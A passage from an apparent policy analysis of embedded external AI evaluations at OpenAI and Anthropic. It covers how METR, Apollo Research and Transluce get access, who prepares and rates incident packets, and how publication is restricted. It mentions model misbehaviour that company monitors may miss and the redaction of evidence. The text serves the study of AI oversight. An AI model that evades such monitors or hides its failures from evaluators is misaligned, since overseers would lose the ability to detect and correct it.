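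An evaluator who works in the AI company's offices will hear colleagues talk about incidents, so they are better suited to preparing packets than to rating them. METR's team at Anthropic could choose the cases, cut the logs and lock the ratings, while METR staff elsewhere acted as reviewers under the same confidentiality rules.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December and access to many past transcripts, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether they may see more than the agreement covers.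 Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

METR's role at OpenAI looks most suitable for choosing cases by conduct. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, including failures the company's own monitors may have missed. METR will have records of the model's behaviour and of what the monitors flagged, and can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. An evaluator restricted to incidents the company had already identified could not find the dead server.

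Either company's terms would make publication difficult. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its complete findings. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, which would make it harder to publish a packet about an engineer's decision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If a company did the same to a case packet, outsiders could read the scores but couldn't check whether the editor had cut the log fairly. A second evaluator with access to the original log would have to check the cuts for them.
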